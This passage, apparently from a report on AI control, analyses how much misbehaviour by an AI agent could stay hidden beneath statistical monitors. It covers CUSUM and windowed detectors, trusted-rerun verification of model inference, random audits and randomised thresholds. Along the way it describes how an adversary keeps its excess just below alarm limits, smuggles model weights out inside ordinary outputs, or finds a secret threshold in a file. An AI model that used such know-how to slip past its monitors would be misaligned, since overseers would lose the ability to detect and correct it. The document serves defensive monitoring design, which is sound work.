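With a 30-day baseline, this gives an allowance of about 420 over 100 days instead of 200, and about 1,500 over 400 days instead of 400. The n² term soon dominates, and the allowance then grows almost in proportion to time. With a 300-day baseline, the 400-day allowance would be about 620.

Real changes in the normal level have a similar effect. Bash and colleagues report that if the noise power fluctuates at random, the sender's total can grow in proportion to n, even when the listener knows the range of the fluctuations, because the listener has no constant level for comparison. Correlation between days is less damaging. If each day's count has a correlation of 0.5 with the next, the allowance over 100 days rises from 200 to about 350 but still grows with the square root of time. A moving baseline removes the limit, because any lasting excess eventually becomes part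 of the baseline.

*On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) criticises earlier work for assuming that the noise is always at the level that makes detection hardest, and instead averages over the likely noise levels. A company that is unsure of its normal rate of disagreement should calculate the possible undetected harm both ways. The worst case gives an upper limit, and the average is a better basis for deciding how much to spend on prevention.

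### Detectors in physical control systems

Control engineers have compared detectors by the same standard: how far false sensor readings could push an industrial process off course without raising an alarm. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (Murguia and Ruths, 2017) studies detectors that predict each reading from a model of the process. These detectors square the difference between reading and prediction and scale it by its normal variation to get a number z. A memoryless detector raises an alarm when a single z exceeds a threshold α. A CUSUM detector adds up the amounts by which successive values of z exceed a constant b.

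In the worst case, the attacker knows the process, the readings and the state of the detector. The largest lasting error is then proportional to √α for the memoryless detector and √b for the CUSUM, a ratio of √(α/b). With two sensors, b can be close to 2, and α has to be 4.6 for a false-alarm rate of 10% or 9.2 for a rate of 1%. The paper's formula therefore gives a ratio of 1.5 at 10% and 2.1 at 1%. The paper concludes that the memoryless detector leaves at least twice the worst-case error of the CUSUM over this whole range, but that is true only near the 1% rate.

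The advantage also depends on tuning. In a simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors and a 2% false-alarm rate, the ratio was only 1.28, because the researchers had set b at 6. With b close to its minimum of 3, the ratio would have been about 1.8. The company's CUSUM has a similar setting, K, which determines how large an excess can continue indefinitely without an alarm.

*Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) tests detectors that add up z over a fixed number of recent readings. The table gives their thresholds for three sensors at a 5% false-alarm rate, with the worst-case error calculated from the same square-root formula. Without an attack, z averages 3.

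| Detector | Threshold per reading | Worst-case error compared with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 7.81 | 1.61 |
| Sum of 4 readings | 5.26 | 1.32 |
| Sum of 50 readings | 3.59 | 1.09 |
| CUSUM | 3.00 | 1.00 |

The gap between the innocent average and the alarm threshold shrinks from 4.81 for one reading to 0.59 for fifty, roughly as the square-root rule predicts. A memoryless detector can match the CUSUM only at a false-alarm rate of around 40%, which is too high for practical use.

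The worst case somewhat overstates the harm an attacker could hide from the CUSUM, because staying exactly at its limit requires knowing the current sum, which depends on every reading since the last reset. Murguia and Ruths regard this as a security advantage over memoryless detectors but leave it out of their comparison. However, their limits on harm apply only to processes that settle down after a disturbance. In an unstable process, a small undetected error can grow without limit under either detector. Software can behave this way too if a fault that an agent introduces into shared code affects every later task that uses it.

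### Checking outputs against a trusted rerun

The best-measured case in AI is checking for a user whether a server ran the model it was supposed to run, which is a simpler question than whether an agent is misbehaving. A verifier can rerun the request on a trusted copy and compare the outputs, but rounding differences make the outputs differ even when the server ran the right model. The verifier therefore needs a tolerance, and researchers have measured what a server could hide within it.

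*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reduces innocent disagreement by giving the server and the verifier the same random seed. The seed fixes the random numbers that decide between likely tokens, so only rounding can make honest machines choose differently. More than 98% of tokens then match exactly. For the others, the verifier measures how far the server's token fell short of the verifier's own first choice, and averages this shortfall over many tokens. The threshold comes from a pool of honest runs. The method detected within 300 tokens whether a server had secretly stored the model's weights in a lower-precision 4-bit format (AUROC above 0.999).

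The pool has to include every kind of hardware the verifier accepts, and each addition can widen the tolerance. When honest runs of one Qwen model came from two types of graphics processor, the differences between the processors made it hard to detect a small change in temperature, from 1.0 to 1.1. Detection was much better when the hardware matched. The company faces the same choice when it decides whether one baseline should cover several kinds of work.

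*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* calculates how much this kind of tolerance could conceal. In its scenario, an attacker who controls a server tries to smuggle out the model's weights inside ordinary answers. For a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information in the outputs, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. In the paper's example, a theft that could otherwise take about a day would take more than 200. The leak could still continue, but defenders would have longer to discover it by other means, and the model may be out of date before the attacker has all of it.

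Less harm can hide within a tighter tolerance. *TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2025) compared two ways to set a tolerance for each operation in a network, such as a matrix multiplication. One used the largest rounding error mathematically possible. The other used errors measured on four types of graphics processor, and for language models it was 100 to 1,000 times tighter. *TAO* then tested attacks designed with knowledge of the tolerances. Up to 2.4% succeeded against the theoretical tolerances on one model, and none succeeded against the measured ones, which also produced no false alarms. A better attack may exist, but these results are a good argument for measuring benign noise instead of assuming the worst case.

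Higher precision reduces the noise itself, as Khatri's experiments with 32-bit numbers showed. Yao and colleagues also ran their models in 32-bit precision. But 32-bit numbers take twice as much memory as 16-bit ones and usually make the model slower.

Bit-exact computation can reduce the tolerance to zero. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that two common programs for running language models gave results identical to the last bit when the hardware type, software versions, number format and batch size were the same. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. A server that avoids these routines and records its batch sizes can therefore be given a pass-or-fail check. Cankaya also wrote a program that predicts the exact results of several types of graphics processor without using a graphics processor.

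Instead of recording the batch size, a server can use routines whose results don't depend on it. An early version reduced the number of requests a server could handle by about 20%, though DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own version. Recording the batch size adds almost no work for the server, but the verifier has to reproduce the server's whole configuration, so an unrecorded software update could make an honest server fail verification.

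A company could use such a check on its language-model reviewer. Karvonen and colleagues mention a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept its servers from choosing the most likely tokens. The check could distinguish a fault like that from a real change in the agent's work. It also takes less compute than generating the verdict again, because the verifier can process the finished text in parallel.

But a rerun can't show that a model's behaviour is acceptable. If the approved model misbehaves, a perfect copy will reproduce the misbehaviour and the check will pass. Exact computation also can't reduce the cross-check's tolerance to zero, because the probe and the reviewer rely on different evidence and would still disagree about some benign tasks.

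### Comparing the defences

**Reducing noise at the source** lowers the allowance under every limit. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amount that can be hidden depends on the noise left after the listener subtracts everything predictable. In the paper's radio model, the hidden total is proportional to the variance of that remaining noise, which the listener must know. For a count of disagreements, the allowance is proportional to the standard deviation. Suppose changes in the mix of work raise the daily standard deviation from 6.8 to 8.4. The allowance over 100 days then rises from 200 to about 250, and the company could bring it back to 200 by charting actual minus predicted disagreements. Somebody would have to maintain the prediction model and keep it free of information that the agent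 controls.

Making the monitors more alike would also reduce the noise, but it would be a mistake because more misbehavior could go undetected. If the correlation between their flags on benign tasks rose from 0.4 to 0.8, normal disagreements would fall from 47 to 16 a day and the 100-day allowance from 200 to 120. But if the correlation between their misses also rose to 0.8, they would disagree on only 10% of misbehaving tasks instead of 40%. The smaller allowance could then hide about 1,300 misbehaving tasks, compared with 530 before.

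**Cumulative limits** are the easiest improvement to make, because they use counts that the company already has. But a 100-day total may reveal a problem only after three months, so the company still needs the daily chart and the CUSUM for larger changes, and every extra chart adds some false alarms. Resets weaken the protection, because starting a new total every 100 days raises the allowance over 400 days from 400 to 800 (four times 200). This is another reason to keep one chart on the original baseline.

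**Random audits** are the only defence here that can catch misbehaviour that every monitor misses. Suppose staff read 10 of the 1,930 unflagged tasks each day, chosen at random. If the unflagged tasks included 580 cases of misbehaviour in total, staff would have a 95% chance of reading at least one, whether the cases occurred over 100 days or 400. The number of cases likely to stay hidden therefore doesn't grow with time, provided that staff recognise the misbehaviour they read and that the first discovery leads to a full investigation. At $25 a task, 100 days of audits cost $25,000.

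The sample must be unpredictable, and the records must be fixed before anyone draws it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies both rules to providers that train or run models for clients. The provider sends the client digital fingerprints of its intermediate results as it works, and the client reveals only later which parts of the computation it will check. A protected area of a processor recomputes those parts and compares them with the record, within a tolerance for rounding. The company could similarly store a fingerprint of every task record outside the agent's reach. This takes storage and some computing time, but it prevents anyone from altering a record without detection after learning that staff will read it.

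Adding a different kind of monitor can reduce the misbehaviour that the existing monitors both miss. *ConfGuard* checks an agent's maintenance decisions against the physical fact that an engine's remaining life can't increase and can't fall faster than the engine is used. Its developers tested it against an attacker who knew its thresholds and tried to alter the sensor data undetected. The attacker's reach fell from 0.529 to 0.046 on healthy engines, and from 0.151 to zero on failing engines, where a successful attack would suppress necessary maintenance. The monitor sent 2.7% of clean cases to people, below its target of 5%.

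For a software agent, rerunning the original tests is a comparable check. Such monitors take work to build, and they protect only what their rule measures. *ConfGuard* did not stop attacks that left the urgency of a repair unchanged but altered other parts of the work order. Attackers could also waste staff time by causing false alarms.

**Undisclosed thresholds** make it harder for an adversary to know how much would go unnoticed. Changing the thresholds at random can have a similar effect even if the method is public. Sandberg (2025) derives conditions under which randomly switching thresholds limits the worst-case damage more than fixed thresholds do, for both memoryless detectors and CUSUMs. For example, the company could lower its daily alarm level from 68 to 61 on a randomly chosen tenth of days. An excess that always brought the count to 67 would then be caught after about 10 days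 on average instead of continuing indefinitely, but high counts would cause a false alarm about every 220 days instead of every 480.

Keeping a fixed threshold secret is less reliable. Staff may reveal it, and an agent working on the company's own systems may come across it in a file. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible, and it may tempt the company to tolerate a loose one. Cryptographers have long followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Yao and colleagues follow it by publishing their tolerances.

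The company should therefore calculate the hidden excess as if the adversary knew every threshold, without counting on secrecy to reduce it. It can still keep its random choices secret until they no longer matter, including which tasks staff will audit and which alarm level applies that day. Afterwards, it should let an independent auditor check that the choices were random.
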